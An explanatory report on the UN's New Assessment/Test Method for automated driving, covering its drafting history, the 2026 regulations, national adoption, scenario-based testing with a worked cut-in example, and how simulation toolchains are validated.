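# The UN's New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) for Automated Driving

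## What the method is, who wrote it and how it became law

The New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) is a United Nations procedure for judging whether an automated vehicle is safe enough for public roads. It combines a catalogue of traffic situations with five kinds of evidence: simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of the vehicles after release. Experts produced a first draft in 2020. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two international regulations that build on it.

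Vehicle rules have traditionally relied on a small number of fixed tests. A brake test, for example, sets the speed, the surface and the load, and the car passes if it stops within a given distance. This is a reasonable way to judge a brake when a human driver decides when to press the pedal, but a poor way to judge an automated system that makes that decision itself.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a human supervising. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides that task into operational functions, such as small corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, and tactical functions, such as deciding whether to overtake and at what speed. Much of what can go wrong with the tactical functions depends on what other people on the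 road do, and a dozen tests cannot cover that. A manufacturer that knew those tests in advance could also tune its system to pass them.

The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed the system. An ODD can be very narrow. The same EU text, for example, covers automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space in a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. A robotaxi in a city centre faces different hazards, so one list of tests would not suit both.

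The NATM therefore starts from scenarios, meaning described traffic situations that can serve as tests, and collects them in a catalogue. Onoda (2021), in *IWG on VMAD*, a set of slides by a co-chair of the group that wrote the method, presented it as this catalogue plus five validation methods, which the group calls pillars:

- Simulation takes the ADS through large numbers of scenarios, including ones too rare or too dangerous to stage.
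- Track tests put the real vehicle through selected scenarios on a closed course, where testers control the conditions and can repeat them.
- Real-world tests expose the vehicle to public traffic and to events that nobody scripted.
- The audit examines how the manufacturer finds and reduces risks, and whether its documents support its safety claims.
- In-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR) obliges the manufacturer to watch its vehicles after release and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

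The NATM combines methods because each has a weakness another can offset. For example, a simulation can cover thousands of variations but may get the physics wrong, and a track test of a handful of those variations can expose the error.

### The groups behind it

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body in Geneva that adopts international vehicle rules. Six working parties prepare its decisions. One of them, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), dates from June 2018, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a consultation paper from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

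GRVA gave the work on automated driving to two informal groups of experts. Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles (FRAV) wrote down what an ADS must be able to do. Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD) worked out how to check that it can, and produced the NATM. In 2021 VMAD's leaders came from Canada, the Netherlands and Japan, and its secretaries came from the engineering standards body SAE International and from JASIC, a Japanese standards centre. Onoda lists four VMAD subgroups, which covered scenarios, simulation, audit and monitoring, and track and real-world tests. Manufacturers took part mainly through OICA, their international association.

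### From a framework document to guidelines

VMAD's instructions came from a framework document on automated vehicles (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2019/34/Rev.2), dated 31 December 2019. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects WP.29's papers and session reports, lists China, the EU, Japan and the United States as the document's sponsors. The passage on validation calls for a design process that leaves an ADS "free of unreasonable safety risks" and for proof of how the vehicle behaves in normal operation, in crash avoidance and when it has to fall back to a safe state. It suggests a mix of simulation, track tests and road tests, which are three of the five pillars later used in the NATM.

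VMAD first finished a smaller job, an assessment for automated lane-keeping systems, in March 2020. A draft of the NATM followed on 8 May 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving* (2020) describes the draft as an overview by VMAD's leadership of where the discussions stood. By March 2021 VMAD had turned it into a "master document" that explained how the catalogue, the pillars and FRAV's requirements would fit together. WP.29 adopted this first master document (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2021/61) in June 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021), the adoption included a recommendation that other UN groups use the text as a reference when they work on automation. The adoption placed no obligations on manufacturers.

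The second iteration (2022/57) ran to 103 pages, up from 46, after 20 subgroup meetings in a few months, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* (2022). GRVA noticed that the document had come to mix description with recommendations, and VMAD agreed to put the recommendations into a separate set of guidelines. In the same discussion, China's expert asked how an assessor should apply the pillars and be sure that together they were sufficient. The Canadian co-chair pointed to the chapter on applying the multi-pillar approach. OICA asked whether the simulation subgroup was working on pass/fail criteria or only on sharing information. When Sweden asked about binding rules under the UN's type-approval treaty, the GRVA chair answered that no party to the treaty had yet requested any.

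WP.29 endorsed the second master document and the first guidelines (2022/58) together in June 2022. VMAD kept revising the guidelines, and WP.29 adopted an updated version (2023/44/Rev.1) in June 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022) records some disagreements during this work. In January 2023 the Canadian co-chair complained that industry was sending fewer people to meetings while pressing for an ambitious timetable with a milestone in 2025. That May, OICA objected that the monitoring provisions would require too much reporting, including information that manufacturers do not have, such as the number of people injured in a crash. In June 2023 the GRVA chair still described the work as part of a "pre-regulatory phase".

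A document of 16 April 2024 (2024/39) combined FRAV's requirements with VMAD's method for checking them. Its title, as given in GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidelines and recommendations for Automated Driving System safety requirements* (2024), ends with the words "to inform regulatory development". WP.29 endorsed the document at its session of 11–15 November 2024, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. WP.29 also asked for it to be published as a brochure. A new informal group on ADS then used it as a starting point for regulations. The group had six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

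### The two regulations of June 2026

The new group had to write for two treaties because countries certify vehicles in two ways. Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type and certifies it before sale. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal standards, without prior approval from an authority. The UN's 1958 Agreement is based on type approval, and its parties recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement leaves certification to each country, and it is the only one of the two that the United States and China belong to.

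GRVA approved both drafts in January 2026. In May its experts found that the ADS group had left out the agreed content of one working paper, and they revised the texts before the vote. WP.29 adopted both regulations on 24 June.

| | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) | UN Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Document | 2026/139, now GTR No. 26 | 2026/137, draft No. 185 |
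| Vehicles | Categories 1 and 2 (passenger and goods vehicles) | Categories M and N (passenger and goods vehicles), L6 and L7 (light four-wheelers) |
| Who assesses | Whoever national law provides for | An approval authority or its technical service |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In the Global Registry since 24 June 2026 | Not in force; objection period still running |

The regulations share the same technical requirements by design. An ADS must be free of unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a phrase that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes from the January draft. The manufacturer must run a safety management system (SMS), a set of organised processes for handling safety risks over the product's life. It must test virtually, on a track and on the road,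 and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS is safe. After release it must monitor and report. The regulations therefore include all five pillars.

Japan's co-chair presented the drafts in March 2026 with the explanation that they rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the GTR, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric". Although the procedure was originally called a test method, it now depends heavily on an assessor's judgement of a safety argument. This gives manufacturers room to use new designs and makes the assessor's competence very important.

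Under the UN Regulation, that assessor is the approval authority to which the manufacturer applies, or a technical service (a testing organisation) that the authority designates. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that only receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The other parties will therefore depend on the granting authority to have understood the safety case. Australia is unusual because it belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals.

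The GTR has to work with or without an approval authority. Amendments of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced a mention of the "approval authority or its designated technical service" in one paragraph with the neutral word "assessment". In a country with self-certification, the manufacturer could in principle collect the same evidence and declare compliance itself.

The two texts also bind countries differently. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote does not change any country's law. Under the 1998 Agreement, as NHTSA explains it, each party is expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of the GTR, and must give WP.29 the reason in writing if it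 concludes it cannot.

The UN Regulation has a stronger effect but takes longer to enter into force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the date of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will not bind a party that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply the regulation from that date. The treaty procedure is too slow for the UN Regulation to meet the timeline in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

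WP.29 also amended about 90 existing UN regulations in June. In 2022, OICA had recommended reviewing them because many of the older rules refer to a driver, which driverless vehicles don't have.

### What the EU, China and the United States have done

The EU put much of this method into binding law four years before the UN did. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 of August 2022 sets out how authorities approve the ADS of fully automated vehicles, and its assessment annex covers traffic scenarios, an audit of the manufacturer, physical tests, the credibility of simulations and in-service reporting. A Commission representative had told WP.29 in March 2022 that the EU was drawing on NATM concepts for its legislation. The regulation applies directly in every member state, and approval authorities or their technical services carry out the assessment.

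Its practical reach has been small, because EU law allowed such vehicles only in small series, up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, and adapted several definitions to the UN texts. The amendment adds a list of basic parking tests, but the approval authority sets their pass and fail criteria and may require further scenarios from within the ODD.

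China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) quotes the industry ministry as saying that the standard will build on the GTR, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person within their ODD. 刘's *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (2026), published in a Chinese business newspaper, reported that the text was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. The standard keeps the multi-pillar method and adds a uniform set of test scenarios. Fixed scenarios make results easier to compare between manufacturers, but they also bring back some of the risk that a manufacturer designs for the test.

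In the United States, NHTSA published the draft GTR in January 2026 and gave the public 30 days to comment. It asked in particular whether the draft conflicted with federal safety standards and how adoption might affect innovation. The United States then voted for the GTR. On 31 July the agency opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance for ADS, possibly with chapters on the SMS and the safety case. Comments are due by 31 July 2027. Such guidance would bring American practice closer to the UN texts without requiring manufacturers to follow them.

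### Decisions since the adoption

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, called the regulations "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". GRVA has treated them that way. At its session of 14–18 September 2026, it dealt with the Guidance and Interpretation Document, which is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements the same way and agree on what counts as evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), GRVA sent it to WP.29 for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. If the UN Regulation is not blocked during the objection period, it will be in force several weeks before WP.29 can adopt the guidance. Some countries had wanted the document sooner, but others feared that a faster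 timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

GRVA also set up a workshop where authorities and manufacturers can compare their experience of applying the two regulations. The workshop first met on 15 October. A second-phase drafting group is scheduled to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The plan in GlobalAutoRegs includes at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

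That group's long list of open items includes remote assistance and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end systems separately because assessors can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions. A British paper of 30 September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in the UN Regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It raises the option of deleting the assessment section.

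## Choosing test scenarios and dividing them among simulation, track and road

### Why a driving record is not enough

The most direct proof of safety would be a record of driving on public roads without a fatal crash. The record would have to be extremely long, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers.

The usual calculation treats crashes as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a manufacturer must drive far enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

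n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

With a benchmark of 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, this comes to about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would need more than 27 years. One fatal crash during that testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. By the same formula, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles.

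A software update can also invalidate the test miles already driven. The formula assumes a constant crash rate, but an update may change how the vehicle drives. The manufacturer can count the earlier miles only if it can show that the update did not affect the behaviour being tested.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, looked for ways to shorten the test distance. They started from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a sensor misreading a scene. In its worked example, an emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Deriving the test distance in the same way for higher levels of automation gives infeasible distances. The researchers found that every proposed shortcut had a missing step or another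 serious weakness, and that none could fully replace road driving. Manufacturers therefore still need road tests, but most of their evidence has to come from scenarios they choose.

### From the ODD to a concrete test

The manufacturer begins by describing the ODD. In the procedure set out in the EU rules, it then lists the objects the vehicle may meet and what each can do, such as a lead vehicle braking, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk or a shopping cart rolling into the lane. Next it matches each event with suitable responses. If another car cuts in, for example, the ADS may yield, slow down, stop or follow it.

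This analysis produces "nominal" scenarios, which cover ordinary traffic in the ODD. The manufacturer adds critical scenarios, such as low sun that blinds a camera, and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks.

Driving data show which situations are common and how they usually unfold. Crash records show which ones injure people, but most of those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated system may fail where a person would not. Expert analysis can fill some of that gap. In a fault tree analysis, for instance, engineers start from an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The European Commission also says that the values for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases.

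The scenarios then pass through three levels of detail. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018), a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center, illustrates them with a cut-in. The functional scenario describes in words how a car approaches in the left lane, overtakes the automated vehicle and moves into the right lane in front of it. A logical scenario expresses this as parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each parameter.

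The example below is a more demanding motorway variant, in which the car that cuts in is slower than the automated vehicle, so the gap shrinks from the start. It uses the speed differences for which the EU rules list thresholds. The other ranges are illustrative.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 80–130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| How much slower the other vehicle is | 10–60 km/h | 40 km/h |
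| Gap when it enters the lane | 5–60 m | 20 m |
| Its sideways speed | 0.3–1.8 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Type of vehicle | Car or motorcycle | Car |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry |

A manufacturer has to support its ranges with evidence, such as measurements of real traffic. Even this simple scenario produces 40,000 concrete scenarios if each of the four numerical parameters takes ten values and there are two vehicle types and two surfaces.

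### When the vehicle must avoid the collision

Some cut-ins leave no vehicle enough room to stop. The European Commission therefore sets a limit based on time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the difference in speed. The clock starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm inside the lane. The ADS must avoid a collision if

TTC ≥ v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v_rel is the difference in speed, β the maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the time the ADS needs to start emergency braking (0.1 s) and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 s). While the vehicle brakes to the other's speed, the gap shrinks by v_rel²/(2β). Dividing that distance by v_rel gives the first term, expressed as a TTC. The other two terms allow for the delay before full braking.

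In the concrete scenario, the speed difference is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s:

11.1 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.18 s

At that speed difference, 1.18 seconds corresponds to a gap of about 13 metres. The scenario has a gap of 20 metres and a TTC of 1.8 seconds, so the ADS must avoid the crash. With a gap of 10 metres, the TTC would be 0.9 seconds and the ADS would not have to avoid the crash. Even then, the ADS may switch from avoiding a crash to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes people safer.

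For a bus with standing passengers, who could fall under hard braking, the rules assume a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, which raises the threshold to 2.47 seconds, or about 27 metres. With or without standing passengers, the duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. The duty applies in all weather, which gives manufacturers a reason to exclude icy roads from the ODD, since no ordinary car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice.

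### Assigning scenarios to the three methods

Each method has its own strengths and limits:

| | Simulation | Track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Complete | High, within what the site and equipment allow | Almost none over other people |
| Realism | Depends on the models | Real vehicle, artificial traffic | Complete |
| Cost | Low per run, high to build | High per run | High, especially for rare events |
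| Danger | None | Low with soft dummy targets | Other road users are exposed |
| Repeatability | Exact, if the model contains no chance | Close | Very poor |

For the cut-in, simulation can run all 40,000 variants, including those that end in a crash. In Hungar's scheme, testers pick out the critical runs, study them in detail and combine the results in a risk chart. Many of these runs would be near the 13-metre limit. Relying on these results requires separate proof that the simulator is accurate enough.

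Testers can then stage a few cut-ins on the track on either side of that limit, with a soft target on a moving platform standing in for the other car. They might use gaps of 11, 13, 15 and 20 metres and repeat each several times. If the real vehicle stops later than the simulated one, the manufacturer has to correct the model and rerun the simulations. The EU rules require track tests with different gaps and speeds, including cut-ins in which a collision is unavoidable. The other vehicle must also accelerate and brake in some runs, and the tests must include motorcycle and bicycle targets where suitable ones exist.

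A test team cannot stage dangerous cut-ins on a public road, but it can record the cut-ins that happen and check whether the ADS anticipates them, restores a safe gap and avoids unnecessary braking. Unnecessary braking matters because a vehicle that braked hard whenever a nearby car drifted towards the lane line would pass the cut-in tests but cause rear-end collisions. The team can also use road data to check whether the chosen ranges are wide enough. If drivers cut in with gaps of four metres, a range that starts at five is too narrow.

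The European Commission does not leave this division entirely to the manufacturer. Approval may draw on simulation but may not rest on it alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so far as they fall within the ODD. In the 2022 text, the track tests must show that the vehicle:

- stays stable in its lane for at least five minutes, including behind a swerving vehicle;
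- changes lanes only when there is room;
- avoids stationary vehicles, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h;
- stops behind a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more;
- copes with cut-ins, and with "cut-outs", in which the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle;
- does not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

The road tests cover situations that are hard to reproduce on a track. The vehicle must handle junctions and roundabouts, obey changing speed limits and police signals, and navigate roadworks, motorway entries and toll stations. Across all the tests, it must also behave predictably and avoid blocking traffic with too many emergency stops.

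### How coverage goes wrong

A vehicle can pass every test in a large catalogue and still be unsafe if the catalogue is poor. The simplest flaw is a missing scenario. For example, varying the parameters of a cut-in scenario will never produce a case in which a trailer comes loose in the next lane. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence about both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and recommends exploratory road driving and long-term fleet tests to find the unknown ones.

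A catalogue can also contain the right scenarios in the wrong proportions, which matters when a manufacturer uses it to estimate overall risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes calculating this risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by its severity, then adding up the results over the whole ODD. If a database from quiet motorways contains one close cut-in per 10,000 km, but the vehicle will drive where there is one per 1,000 km, the estimated risk from close cut-ins will be ten times too low, even if every simulation is perfect.

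Tests known in advance also distort the result. The pedestrian in the EU track tests crosses at 5 km/h, so a manufacturer could tune its system for that speed and neglect faster pedestrians, such as a running child. The rules partly counter this by letting the authority choose the parameter combinations and add scenarios from the ODD. They also require the manufacturer to demonstrate safe behaviour in conditions the tests did not cover.

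Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose linking existing scenario databases to improve coverage. At present, each organisation collects scenarios from one region or country and stores them in its own format. In a federated system, each database stays with its host and connects to a shared layer through an interface. A user enters an ODD once and receives matching scenarios from all the databases. The EU research project SUNRISE built such a layer. SYNERGIES, which continues this work, is adding measures of how well a selection of scenarios represents and covers an ODD, and tools that document each search so that others can reconstruct it.

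This would help a manufacturer whose own data come from one country, and it would let an authority check how the manufacturer chose its tests. It would not reveal scenarios missing from every database, and the coverage measures are still under development.

The paper also lists what is still needed to put the NATM into practice, since GRVA supplied a framework without the methods or tools to apply it. Manufacturers have to validate the databases, selection tools and track equipment as well as the simulator. Researchers still have to develop methods for monitoring vehicles in service. Above all, assessors need agreed numerical acceptance criteria, because even a complete set of tests is of limited use without them.

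### How much testing is enough

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, raised the same problem during the consultation on the draft GTR. In a letter to NHTSA of 23 February 2026, it supported combining virtual, track and road tests but objected that the draft sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The draft requires manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios that means or how to measure foreseeability. The Alliance warned that this creates "an infinite test space".

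The objection is especially strong under self-certification. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can determine whether they comply. Under type approval, an authority can at least decide before sale whether the evidence is adequate. An American manufacturer might learn only after a crash that a regulator or court disagrees with its judgement.

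The Alliance also argued that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful human driver" whom an ADS must match. The draft does not define how well such a driver performs or how to show that an ADS performs as well. Crash statistics cannot provide the benchmark because they include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In its letter, the Alliance quoted NHTSA's earlier statement that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist".

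The benchmark is easier to define for single manoeuvres. Researchers can put people in a driving simulator, make the cut-ins steadily tighter and record when most drivers can no longer avoid a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rule for automated lane-keeping systems, includes two models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which motorway collisions are preventable. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe another approach, in which expert assessors rate people's driving and researchers turn acceptable behaviour into formulas. So far it has a proof of concept only for keeping distance on a highway, and covering all of Europe's traffic situations and driving cultures would take far more work.

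It is also unclear whether a human is the right benchmark for every manoeuvre. The EU cut-in formula allows the ADS 0.1 seconds to start braking. Elsewhere, the same rules use a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for traffic approaching a merging vehicle. Using 1.5 seconds in the cut-in example would increase the required gap from about 13 metres to almost 29. A regulator that required only human performance in cut-ins would give up much of the benefit of the ADS's faster reaction.

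The Alliance for Automotive Innovation prefers the absence of "unreasonable risk" as an interim standard, and the GTR also contains this standard. It can still require a comparison with human drivers, because the EU rules define unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. In its letter, the Alliance also asks for clear thresholds and for manufacturers to be free to choose how they demonstrate safety, which are hard to combine.

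Regulators have reasons to set the required outcome and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. A threshold that suits a parking system would be meaningless for a motorway truck, so the EU rules treat their figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as indicative and accept other metrics if the manufacturer can justify them. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules as neutral about technology and use, which leaves room for new designs. According to UN News, UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, also argues that common rules save manufacturers from having to meet different national ones. That benefit depends on authorities reaching similar judgements from similar evidence, which is harder without shared thresholds.

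The cut-in formula suggests a partial compromise, in which regulators can set numerical limits for well-understood manoeuvres and use argument and review to judge whether the whole catalogue is complete. The industry's objections do not appear to have produced such limits in the GTR. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) lists changes of 15 May 2026 on matters such as the driver's gaze, deceleration and video recording, but none to either disputed standard. The planned guidance document could give examples of adequate coverage without an amendment to either regulation.

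## Showing that a simulation can be trusted

Most test runs are done in simulation. Simulation also influences which tests are run on the track, because engineers usually search for the dangerous variants of a scenario in simulation and then repeat those physically. If the simulator makes a dangerous variant look harmless, the track team may never test it.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran et al., 2025) describes a program that automated this search to test a motion planner on a simulated two-lane highway. After some initial runs, the program estimated how dangerous the untried combinations of speeds and positions were, and used the estimate to choose the next run. It found the groups of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than testing a full grid of combinations. However, such a search relies on the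 simulator's results, so it can miss hazards that the simulator fails to reproduce.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulator error. A simulator can produce failures that would not happen on the road, and these false alarms waste engineers' time. More seriously, it can make driving easier than it is in reality, which creates false confidence and can put an unsafe vehicle on the road.

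### Which parts are real

"Simulation" covers several set-ups, which the European Commission defines in its 2022 rules:

| Set-up | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing: even the driving logic is a model | The whole vehicle and its surroundings |
| Software in the loop | Driving software, on ordinary computers | On-board hardware, vehicle and surroundings |
| Hardware in the loop | Final hardware of a subsystem, with its final software | The rest of the vehicle and its surroundings |
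| Vehicle in the loop | A test vehicle on a track or test bed | Some or all of the surroundings |

Each set-up can reveal different faults. For instance, a processing delay that appears on the vehicle's own control unit may not appear on a fast office computer. But if that control unit receives simulated radar signals, the test provides no evidence that the radar model is right. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend recording separately whether the road, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the vehicle's motion and the control computer are real or simulated.

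Some toolchains (combinations of simulation tools) leave out a part on purpose. In its virtual crash-avoidance tests, Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety-rating programme, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception and simplify the vehicle's dynamics. A toolchain that assumes perfect perception can test how a car responds to a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether the car would detect the pedestrian.

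It also matters whether the simulated traffic can react. In a closed-loop test, the other vehicles respond to the ADS. In an open-loop test, the ADS processes a fixed recording, so if it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the traffic behind still moves as it did in the recording.

### Managing and describing the toolchain

The check that a simulation is accurate enough for the safety claim resting on it is called a credibility assessment. A July 2024 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs turned the UN guidelines on this subject into draft provisions for the two regulations. The European Commission had already written a detailed version into EU law, which looks at five properties of a toolchain:

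- capability: what it can simulate, and with what risks;
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- usability: what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the ODD and the planned assessment.

The depth of the assessment depends on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the results influence the ADS. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

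The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain used to produce certification data, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. Without this record, an engineer could improve the tyre model and still rely on a comparison between the old model and reality.

The manufacturer must also show why it trusts the staff who validate the toolchain and the staff who use it to test the ADS. A user who does not know a model's limits can misuse an accurate simulator. If a supplier provides part of the toolchain, the manufacturer has to explain why it trusts that part too.

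The records must also describe the real-world data, including noise, sensor bias and sampling rate, and how engineers calibrated the models, or adjusted them to fit those data. Calibration and validation should use different track runs, because a model tuned to match a run will agree with it.

Finally, the manufacturer describes what the toolchain is for, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable. A proposal of 10 June 2026 to amend the draft GTR sought to make this explicit by adding paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to record the scope and limits of each toolchain. Each needs its own record because a manufacturer may use one toolchain for braking and another for cameras, and evidence for the first does not show that the second is reliable.

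### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks whether the computer solves the model correctly. Engineers look for programming errors, compare results with exact solutions where these exist, and try many combinations of inputs to find unstable or unrealistic behaviour. They also estimate numerical errors. In the cut-in example, where the vehicles' speeds differ by 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 1.1 metres in each 0.1-second step of the simulation. If halving the step changes the outcome, the original step was too coarse.

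A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs affect the result most. In the same cut-in, braking 0.1 seconds later increases the gap needed by 1.1 metres, and braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² increases it by about 2 metres. The braking delay and the deceleration therefore need careful measurement.

Validation checks whether the model matches reality. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment of braking, and justifies how large a difference between simulation and reality it will accept. It can validate a sensor or vehicle model separately, or the whole system. Only a test of the whole system can show how the errors of the separate models combine.

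The last step estimates how far the results could be wrong. The manufacturer sets ranges for the uncertain inputs and runs the simulation across them. Suppose that in the cut-in, the delay could be as long as 0.35 seconds instead of the best estimate of 0.25, and the deceleration as low as 5.5 m/s² instead of 6. The gap needed to avoid a crash would then rise from about 13 metres to 15. The manufacturer should not rely on simulation alone to claim that the vehicle would avoid a crash at gaps between those two values.

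The European Commission also asks manufacturers to distinguish between natural variation and uncertainty they can reduce. For example, more measurements can narrow down an unknown radar property, but other drivers' behavior will always vary. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer must be able to rerun it with exactly the same result so that engineers can investigate a failure.

All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer keeps up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. The GTR has similar requirements. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a blog post by the simulation company rFpro, notes that the draft requires numerical error estimates and an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

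### Comparing six cut-ins

Suppose a manufacturer drives six cut-ins on a dry track in daylight and repeats them in simulation. In each, the automated vehicle travels at 120 km/h and the other vehicle is 40 km/h slower. The manufacturer compares the minimum TTC (the lowest time to collision during a run) on the track with that in simulation. Before the first run, it sets a tolerance of 0.15 seconds for the difference. All the figures are invented.

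| Other vehicle | Gap at cut-in | Minimum TTC on track | Minimum TTC in simulation | Simulation minus track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 m | 2.50 s | 2.45 s | −0.05 s |
| Car | 25 m | 2.05 s | 2.00 s | −0.05 s |
| Car | 20 m | 1.58 s | 1.52 s | −0.06 s |
| Car | 17 m | 1.22 s | 1.14 s | −0.08 s |
| Car | 15 m | 0.91 s | 0.80 s | −0.11 s |
| Motorcycle | 20 m | 1.17 s | 1.52 s | +0.35 s |

The average difference is zero, because five small errors in one direction cancel a large one in the other. The average absolute error is 0.12 seconds, which is within the tolerance, and the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.96. But in the motorcycle run, the simulation overestimates the safety margin by more than twice the tolerance.

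One possible cause is that the real radar detects the narrow motorcycle 0.3 seconds later than it detects a car, and the radar model omits this delay. In that case, the real vehicle needs a gap of about 16 metres to avoid the motorcycle, while the simulated vehicle needs only 13. At 15 metres, the simulated vehicle would narrowly avoid the motorcycle, but the real one would hit it at a relative speed of about 12 km/h. The EU formula requires the vehicle to avoid that crash.

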